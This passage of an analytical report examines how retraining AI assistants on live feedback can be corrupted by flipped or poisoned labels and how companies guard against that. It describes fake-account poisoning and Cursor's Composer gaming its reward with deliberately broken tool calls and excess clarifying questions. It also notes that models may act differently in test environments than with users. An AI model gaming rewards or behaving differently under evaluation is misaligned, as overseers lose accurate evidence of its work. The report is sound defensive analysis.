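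The same attack looks mild under the regret formula. With T = 100,000, √T is about 316, so 250 flips add less regret than ordinary learning does. If d is 10, the formula gives 10 × (316 + 250) = 5,660. Both findings can be true, because regret adds up losses over all requests. If quality runs from −1 to 1, one round can add at most 4 points of regret, since regret counts both options shown. If 100 of the 100,000 requests concern gift cards, answering all of them as badly as possible would add 400 points, so a learner could fail every customer who asks about gift cards and still stay well within its bound.

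Caps work best where accounts are hard to get and honest people contribute little each. They do almost nothing at the example desk, where 20 operators each make about nine corrections per day. A cap of five would discard 44% of the corrections and still leave every operator with a 5% share. The desk does have a different advantage, because no one can register there as 50 operators.

Caps also do nothing about shared mistakes. If everyone misremembers the refund rule, each additional honest account adds up to five more wrong examples.

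### Averages that ignore outliers

Another approach, robust averaging, combines feedback so that extreme values have little influence. Suppose the company calculates how far each account's feedback would move the score of an answer about gift card refunds. Nine honest accounts would each move it by +1 and one attacker by −100. The ordinary average is −9.1, so the attacker decides the outcome. The median, or middle value, is +1, and so is a trimmed average that drops the highest and lowest values.

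This protection depends on how many accounts give false feedback, and exaggerating that feedback doesn't help the attacker. The median works as long as honest accounts are in the majority, and a trimmed average works as long as the attacker has no more accounts than the company trims from each end. An attacker who can create enough accounts can defeat both. If 50 fake accounts each move the score by −1, against nine honest ones, the median is −1. Trimming nine accounts from each end removes all the honest feedback and leaves 41 of the fakes.

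The 50 accounts would be a small minority among 20,000, but only accounts that give feedback on gift cards affect this average. A robust average over all feedback wouldn't solve this, because it would treat a rare but correct view as an outlier. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, warns developers in general terms not to filter out legitimate minority feedback as noise.

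*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that limits the influence of individual comparisons, regardless of how many accounts they came from. For a simple type of model, the damage from flipping the preference in a pair depends only on how different the two answers' features are, so the company can calculate it before training. If the company expects at most C flips, it removes the C pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, whether or not anyone has flipped them. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

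The method comes with a guarantee, but its worst-case bound can be weaker than the bound for ordinary training. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, for example, 1,000 might have an impact of 2 and the rest 0.2. With ordinary training, 1,000 flips can shift the average training signal by at most 1,000 × 2 / 100,000 = 0.02. Trimming the 1,000 high-impact pairs reduces that limit to 0.002. But deleting those pairs, most of them unflipped, also shifts the signal, by up to 0.022 according to the paper's formula. The total is 0.024, compared with 0.02 for ordinary training. Trimming helps only if the model can learn most of what the deleted pairs contain from the remaining ones, which can't be assumed in a worst-case bound.

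Trimming sometimes helped in experiments by Yang and colleagues, who flipped 30% of 160,000 real comparisons and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the highest-impact pairs, trimming cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. It helped much less against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen target. There, trimming combined with a penalty for moving away from a reference model gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. With smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the flips. The guarantee also fails if the defender guesses too low a number of flips, while guessing too high discards more uncorrupted data.

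### From the theorem to a retrained assistant

The main gap between these results and a real assistant is that Di and colleagues assume quality is a weighted sum of known features, whereas a language model learns its own features, which change as it trains. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) gives a bound for more general families of reward functions, but it assumes numerical rewards and an attacker who chooses in advance which rounds to corrupt.

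Even if fixed features were good enough, there would be too many of them for the bound to be useful. Suppose an assistant represents each answer with d = 4,000 features. Over T = 1 million rounds, d√T is 4,000 × 1,000 = 4 million. The worst possible regret, at 4 points a round, is also 4 million, so the bound rules nothing out, even with no flipped labels.

The slope m makes this worse. When one answer is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so the choice gives little information about the size of the gap. With the Bradley-Terry formula, 1/m is 9.5 if quality gaps can reach two points, 57 if they can reach four and 405 if they can reach six. A second method from Di and colleagues removes 1/m from the √T term, but the factor remains in the term for flips because an attacker can wait for a lopsided comparison.

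The theorem also assumes that the right answer never changes. When the refund period goes from ten days to five, every earlier label in favor of ten becomes wrong, and a desk with thousands of them would immediately exceed any reasonable allowance. Deleting feedback that depends on the old policy would fix most of this problem, if the company has recorded which feedback that is.

Oh extends the result to feedback that arrives late and gets regret of the order of d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay in rounds if delays vary randomly. Later outcomes are more reliable evidence, but waiting for them increases D. At a desk with 1,000 drafts a day, waiting 30 days for an outcome means a delay of 30,000 rounds, which adds as much to the formula as 30,000 flips.

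Requests to a live assistant aren't independent, since an outage can bring a hundred similar complaints in an hour. Some bandit results require independent requests, but Di and colleagues allow any sequence and compare the learner with the best answer to each request as it arrives. However, their learner chooses both options and deliberately shows unfamiliar ones to learn about them. A desk that sends one draft per customer doesn't explore this way.

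### What a guarantee still buys

The negative results are more useful here than the positive ones because they also apply to language models. A method that works for language models in general would have to work in the simple cases too, and there no method can avoid losses proportional to the number of flips. Nor can any method do nearly as well as possible on clean data while tolerating many more than √T flips. A vendor therefore can't provide full protection against an unknown number of strategic lies without making ordinary learning worse.

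The formula can also help a company decide where to check. When it is applied to a single topic, T is the number of comparisons on that topic. For a topic with a million comparisons, it takes about 1,000 patterned errors to do as much damage as ordinary learning does. For gift card refunds, with 100 comparisons, it takes about ten, and two accounts could supply those under a cap of five per account. Having a second reviewer check every correction on such rare topics would cost little, because there are so few corrections to check.

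## What do companies that retrain on live feedback check, and what have they measured?

No one has yet proved a useful limit on the damage bad feedback can do to a language model, so companies rely on practical checks. Airbnb, Cursor and NVIDIA have each described a working system in some detail. They report whether people liked the new version, whether annotations were consistent and how fast the system ran. None has published how often its correctors are wrong.

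### Airbnb: do operators agree with themselves?

In Airbnb's 2025 pilot, Zhao and colleagues worked with 40 operators who answered customers in the United States by message and had hours rather than seconds to reply. Each operator annotated about 11 cases a day, and the pilot collected more than 5,000, which would take 40 people about 12 working days at that rate. The median times for the four annotation steps add up to about six minutes a case, or roughly an hour a day. Zhao and colleagues report that these operators were about as productive as colleagues who didn't annotate.

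Before the pilot, people annotated logged conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and each model update took three months. To compare the two methods, human experts and a language model checked whether each annotation conflicted with what the operator told the customer. The table gives the share of annotations without a conflict.

| Judgment | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft is better | 63.5% | 83.2% |
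| Whether to use it | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Whether the documents behind it were relevant | 43.6% | 92.3% |

The paper's measure of agreement tests whether annotations are consistent, not whether they are correct. An operator who wrongly believes that refunds take ten days will prefer the draft with that figure, send it, and mark an outdated policy page as relevant. All three annotations would agree with the reply but be wrong. The measure still helps catch misplaced clicks and careless answers. Offline annotators may also have been judging replies that a colleague had written, which would lower their agreement even if their judgment was just as good.

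The 83.2% figure is also doubtful because agreement on preferences was only about 67% in a second experiment with the same tool and about 2,000 cases. Agreement on the other two judgments was close to the earlier figures. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 67% is typical, live annotation improved agreement on preferences by three or four points instead of 20.

The second experiment compared annotating before replying to the customer with annotating afterwards. The timing mattered only when operators named documents the system had missed. Agreement on those was 76.5% before the reply and 63.9% after it, perhaps because operators forget what they had to look up. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing documents immediately and making the other annotations after the reply.

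They justify using a language model as a reviewer by its correlation of over 0.90 with the human reviewers. But the paper's eight pairs of average scores, for four steps at two times, also give a correlation of 0.90. A correlation between these averages would show that the model and the humans find the same steps difficult, but not that they object to the same annotations.

### What did Airbnb's filter add?

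Another language model filtered the annotations before training. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the models that find and rank documents, and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. The share of relevant documents among the first 75 results was 70.8% with the filter and 67.0% without it. The overlap between the documents the model cited and those people cited rose from 0.112 to 0.131. Helpfulness and the share of correct replies did not change significantly.

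Even these gains are uncertain. Three of the scores without the filter match, to three decimal places, those the paper gives elsewhere for models trained on the old offline annotations, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they are the same scores, the comparison measures the combined effect of the filter and live annotation.

Filtering out a third of the examples left the share of correct replies, the measure that matters most to a customer, unchanged at 88.0%. The filter checks for annotations that conflict with the operator's reply or with the instructions given to the model, so it would keep a false correction that an operator made consistently.

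Retraining on live annotations raised the overall share of correct replies from 85.1% to 88.2%, compared with 86.8% after retraining on offline annotations. Operators judged whether the replies were correct, so a reply that repeated a mistaken belief they shared would have counted as correct. The test cases also came from the live annotations, which probably favored the model trained on those annotations.

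A smaller result fits the concern that people reward convincing answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only preferences where the operator had also adopted the reply, helpfulness dropped back to 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Checking that the operator also used the reply seems to be an easy way to improve the data.

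### Cursor: a new version every five hours

Cursor's system has much less human review. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that each cycle collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people using Composer, the company's coding model. Software converts these users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. One of the tests is CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering.

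Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for an answer fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many people took part, how uncertain the figures are, or whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. Those two measures are also close to what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence that the code improved.

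Because the cycle is short, Cursor can train almost entirely on reactions to the current model. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is still noisy and that large batches are needed to see progress. Reactions to an older model would make training even harder, because the current model might no longer produce the answers that drew those reactions.

Cursor describes two ways Composer exploited its reward. In the first, Cursor had been discarding examples where the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0. If the model has a 20% chance of success, trying scores −0.6 on average, so a broken call scores higher. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor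 fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

Filtering out bad examples is fairly safe when a model imitates the ones that remain, but in reinforcement learning the model can learn to produce whatever the filter discards.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model asked them, and the share of responses with edits was falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A release gate could easily miss such a decline if it compares each version only with the one before. A drop of 0.5% per version looks like noise, but it compounds to 16% over a week's 34 versions.

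In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded a few weeks after Composer 2 launched, the model's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that Cursor still updates the model every few hours, using signals that a user was happy or sad. He declined to describe the reward used to train Composer 2 when asked about it. He also says that a model has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad one and so won't supply feedback.

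Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides infrastructure for the training, points out on the same podcast that in a simulator, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and have its results compared. The model gets only one attempt at a real user's request, so Rad and colleagues' more hopeful analysis of checker errors doesn't directly apply.

Cassano adds that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. Cassano was talking about training, but a release gate is also an artificial environment, so passing the gate may not show how the model will behave with users.

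For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor describes a more precise way to correct a single mistake. One bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the probabilities it would have had with the hint. A similar method could work with live feedback if a user's complaint identified the faulty step, though a false complaint would then train a wrong correction into a specific step just as precisely.

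### NVIDIA: what is behind a thumbs-down?

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about topics such as benefits and company policy. It serves more than 30,000 employees, of whom about 800 use it in a given week. In its first three months, employees gave it 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. They ask about 2,000 questions a week, so they left roughly one rating for every 20 questions.

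The assistant first sends each question to one of seven specialized components. It may then rephrase the question before searching for documents. The researchers looked for failures at these two steps:

| Cause of the complaint | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question sent to the wrong component | 26 | 5.25% |
| Question rephrased wrongly | About 16 | 3.2% |
| Other | 453 | 91.5% |

For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The rephrasing figure is an estimate because the researchers read only 250 of the complaints by hand and found this too slow to do at scale.

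The "other" category must include real failures, such as missing documents and invented facts. It could also include complaints about correct answers, for instance from an employee who disliked the vacation policy. Shukla and colleagues warn that users' comments sometimes misidentify what went wrong, but they don't count how many complaints were mistaken, so there is no way to calculate an error rate for thumbs-down ratings from the paper.

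The paper does report errors by an AI judge, which flagged 140 questions as having gone to the wrong component. Only 32 of them had, so the other 108, or 77%, were false alarms. The paper says that the judge detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%", which appears to be the false-alarm figure misread as a success rate. If the judge checked all 1,224 rated questions, it wrongly flagged only about 9% of those that had gone to the right place. Most of its corrections were still wrong because routing errors were rare. Operators of a support assistant likewise have fewer real errors to fix as the assistant improves.

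The data for a new router combined the 32 confirmed errors with 729 other examples. There were also 729 thumbs-up ratings, so NVIDIA seems to have assumed that a question was routed correctly if the user was satisfied. That assumption is reasonable, but it affects the test. Both the old router and its much smaller replacement scored 96%, and the old router would score about 96% automatically if its own choices supplied 729 of the 761 labels. The result shows that a small model can copy the old one and answer in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26, but it provides little evidence about whether user feedback made the routing more accurate.

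For rephrasing, the researchers chose four real mistakes and had a language model generate 5,000 similar examples. A new model scored 77.5% on 500 held-out examples and the old one scored 73.8%, a difference of about 19 examples. All 500 were modeled on the same four mistakes.

Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing each update to a small group first and having a rollback plan, but they don't report what result would trigger a rollback. They also mention that company policy restricted them from storing complete questions and answers, an obstacle that gets little attention elsewhere. Without the full text, nobody can later check whether a rating was deserved.

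### Release gates and rollback

A release gate tests a new version before users see it. Rollback restores an earlier version after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared the two in an experiment on robot skills. The researchers deliberately put worse versions into the update process and tried three policies:

- Release every version.
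- Release a version only if its average reward over 30 new trials is no more than 10% below the current version's.
- Release every version, but restore the previous one if performance falls more than 15% below its recent level.

Without the gate, bad versions that got through lowered the reward by 14.5% on average. In 11 of 12 cases the robot recovered after about one more round of training, and in the twelfth it didn't recover within the period measured. The researchers conclude that a gate should come first, with rollback as a backup, because rollback can happen only after users have encountered the fault. The robot's reward showed its performance immediately, but for a support assistant rollback may come much later, because a customer given a wrong refund date might not complain for a week.

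*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a more gradual release of a large conversational assistant. The new system first processed requests while the old one still answered users. It then served a small share of the traffic, with an immediate fallback, before expanding by region and language. The old system stayed available throughout. Releasing in stages limits how many people a bad version reaches and can reveal faults that no fixed test covers. Cursor's pace would leave only a few hours for all the stages.

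Gates also depend on their tests having the right answers, so an outdated test will block a version that has learned a new rule. Rollback removes the bad version but not the feedback that produced it, so the next round of training can reproduce the fault unless somebody finds and deletes that feedback.

Some newer systems avoid the problem by not using live feedback to update the model's weights. The *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) improves its instructions and document search instead of retraining the model directly, and each change gets a version number and must pass a check before it is used. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), records from a customer-service assistant go into review queues and test sets and don't directly change the assistant's rules. Learning this way is presumably slower, but mistakes are easier to undo.

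Human review does not guarantee that the test answers are right, either. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system for auditing delivery records in which people see the AI's answer while reviewing every case. The paper treats their decisions as ground truth, obtained at no extra cost. Suggestions strongly influence people's judgments, so some of those decisions probably repeat the AI's mistakes. The paper also suggests that cases where the AI is confident could gradually skip human review. A company that did this would need to keep auditing a random sample of those cases to find the AI's errors in them.

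### Replaying old feedback

A model trained only on this week's feedback can forget what it learned earlier. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing older examples into each round of training. At Airbnb, replay improved the precision of document search by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new annotations alone. The model that wrote replies used equal amounts of old and new data, while the ranking model worked best with a ratio of one to two.

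The model that found documents did best when its training data included cases where the annotator and the reviewer disagreed, but the model that ranked them did best without those cases. A company might therefore need to test its filter separately on each model.

Replay slows the spread of a new mistake because this week's false corrections make up a smaller share of the training data. But it also keeps training the model on old mistakes and on answers that a policy change has made wrong. Airbnb doesn't report how it removes outdated annotations.

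### A test with poisoned logs

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines filtering, replay, a gate and rollback. The researchers work at Fastino Labs, which sells such a system. An AI agent reads records of a small model's failures, decides which are safe to learn from, builds a training set and retrains the model. If the model already has task-specific training, the agent adds 10–20% of the model's earlier training data to the new set.

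Each round starts from the original base model rather than the last retrained version, so going back to an earlier dataset also removes the influence of all data added since.

By default, the agent accepts a new version only if it scores at least 96% on the earlier failures and gets no more than two previously correct answers wrong. The new version must also stay within the two-answer limit on the previous round's questions, which helps against slow declines. The effect of this strict limit depends on the number of questions. With 198, as in one of the paper's case studies, a version that breaks 3% of previously correct answers would pass about 6% of the time, and one that breaks 1% would pass 68% of the time. The limit doesn't protect rare topics that are missing from the 198 questions.

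For the main experiment, the researchers created artificial usage logs from six public benchmarks and used one of the benchmarks with two models. Some inputs had harmless noise, such as typos. Others were "poisonous", meaning that training on them would teach the wrong behavior. For example, one math problem said somebody "didn't buy" something, but its answer assumed they had. The logs arrived in three stages of about 500, with the poisonous share rising from 15% to 25% and then 40%.

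The baseline was naive retraining, which used all the feedback and always released the retrained model. About half of its poisonous examples had a wrong correction, and about 20% had a right one by chance. Roughly 30% of its noisy failures had no correction, so the model trained on its own wrong answers.

The final gaps were large, from 16.5 to 43 points. But the two systems also differed before any poison arrived:

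| Benchmark | Gap before poison | Final gap | Change with naive retraining | Change with Pioneer Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 16.5 | −6.9 | +5.3 |
| School math, Llama 3.2-3B | 8.0 | 20.3 | −5.3 | +7.0 |
| Science questions | 21.3 | 22.6 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Trivia | 39.5 | 43.0 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| Programming | 14.6 | 17.8 | −1.9 | +1.3 |
| News summaries | 28.0 | 36.6 | −4.4 | +4.2 |
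| Dialogue summaries | 13.9 | 24.6 | −4.9 | +5.8 |

Naive retraining lowered scores by at most 6.9 points between the first version and the last, not by the "up to 43 points" reported in the paper's abstract. The 43 points are the final gap between the two systems on trivia, and 39.5 of them were already there when both systems had trained only on clean data. The largest fall was on school math with Qwen, where the score dropped from 71.6% to 62.6% in the first stage and then rose to 64.7%, although the share of poison kept increasing. On science questions, naive retraining improved slightly.

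Pioneer Agent's scores could not fall, because the system kept the previous version whenever a new one did worse. Its steady improvement is therefore partly a result of the design, and may also be partly luck. The agent could try two new versions per stage, so its final score could be the best of seven. If it chose between versions using the same roughly 450 questions that produced the reported score, picking the highest scorer of seven equally good versions could add up to 2.5 points by chance. The gains on trivia and programming were about that size or smaller.

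In another experiment, every example had a correct answer, including the noisy ones. On 572 questions, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, naive retraining 64.4%, and training only on clean data 71.2%. Leaving out the noisy examples therefore worked almost as well as the agent, which led by about six questions. Naive retraining did badly even with correct labels, so a good part of the damage came from the strange inputs rather than from mistaken correctors.

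The main limitation for a support desk is that the experiment didn't test whether the agent would notice a wrong answer to a normal question, such as when an operator misremembers a refund rule. The artificial correctors made mistakes only on corrupted inputs, which a language model can often recognize by reading them. The paper also has no version with only the filter or only rollback, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

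In a case study on sorting customer requests into 30 types, the model had handled 84.9% of 2,999 requests correctly. After one round of retraining, it got 450 of its 453 earlier failures right and one of 198 previously correct answers wrong. The agent then added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining failures, but the score on the earlier failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it sensibly rolled back the change. The training set included corrected versions of the failures used to test the model, so the 99.3% partly measures how well the model memorised them. One of the three remaining failures was a question about the weather that the benchmark had labelled as a question about a replacement card, so a stricter test for accepting retrained models would have favoured a model that learned the wrong label.

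### What the companies leave out

None of these accounts explains how the system would detect someone who deliberately gives false corrections. Airbnb's risk is probably the smallest, since it knows who its operators are and can compare their annotations with their replies. Cursor's large batches would dilute one dishonest user's feedback on a common task, but perhaps not on a programming library that hardly anyone else uses. The accounts also don't mention gold questions, which have known answers and would let Airbnb measure an error rate, which it can't get from agreement scores.

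| | Airbnb | Cursor | NVIDIA | Fastino Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector reliability | Consistency with the operator's own reply; error rate undisclosed | Undisclosed | Mistaken ratings not counted | Error rates set by the simulation |
| Audits of feedback | Experts and a language model look for inconsistent annotations | Undisclosed | 250 of 495 complaints read by hand; none reported for thumbs-up ratings | Known benchmark answers; no audit of real correctors |
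| Malicious users | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Hostile inputs simulated; lying correctors not tested |
| Release gate | Fixed test cases and AI judges; pass mark undisclosed | Test suites including CursorBench; pass mark undisclosed | Staged release recommended; pass mark undisclosed | 96% on earlier failures and at most two regressions, by default |
| Rollback | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Recommended; actual use undisclosed | Automatic, with an example |
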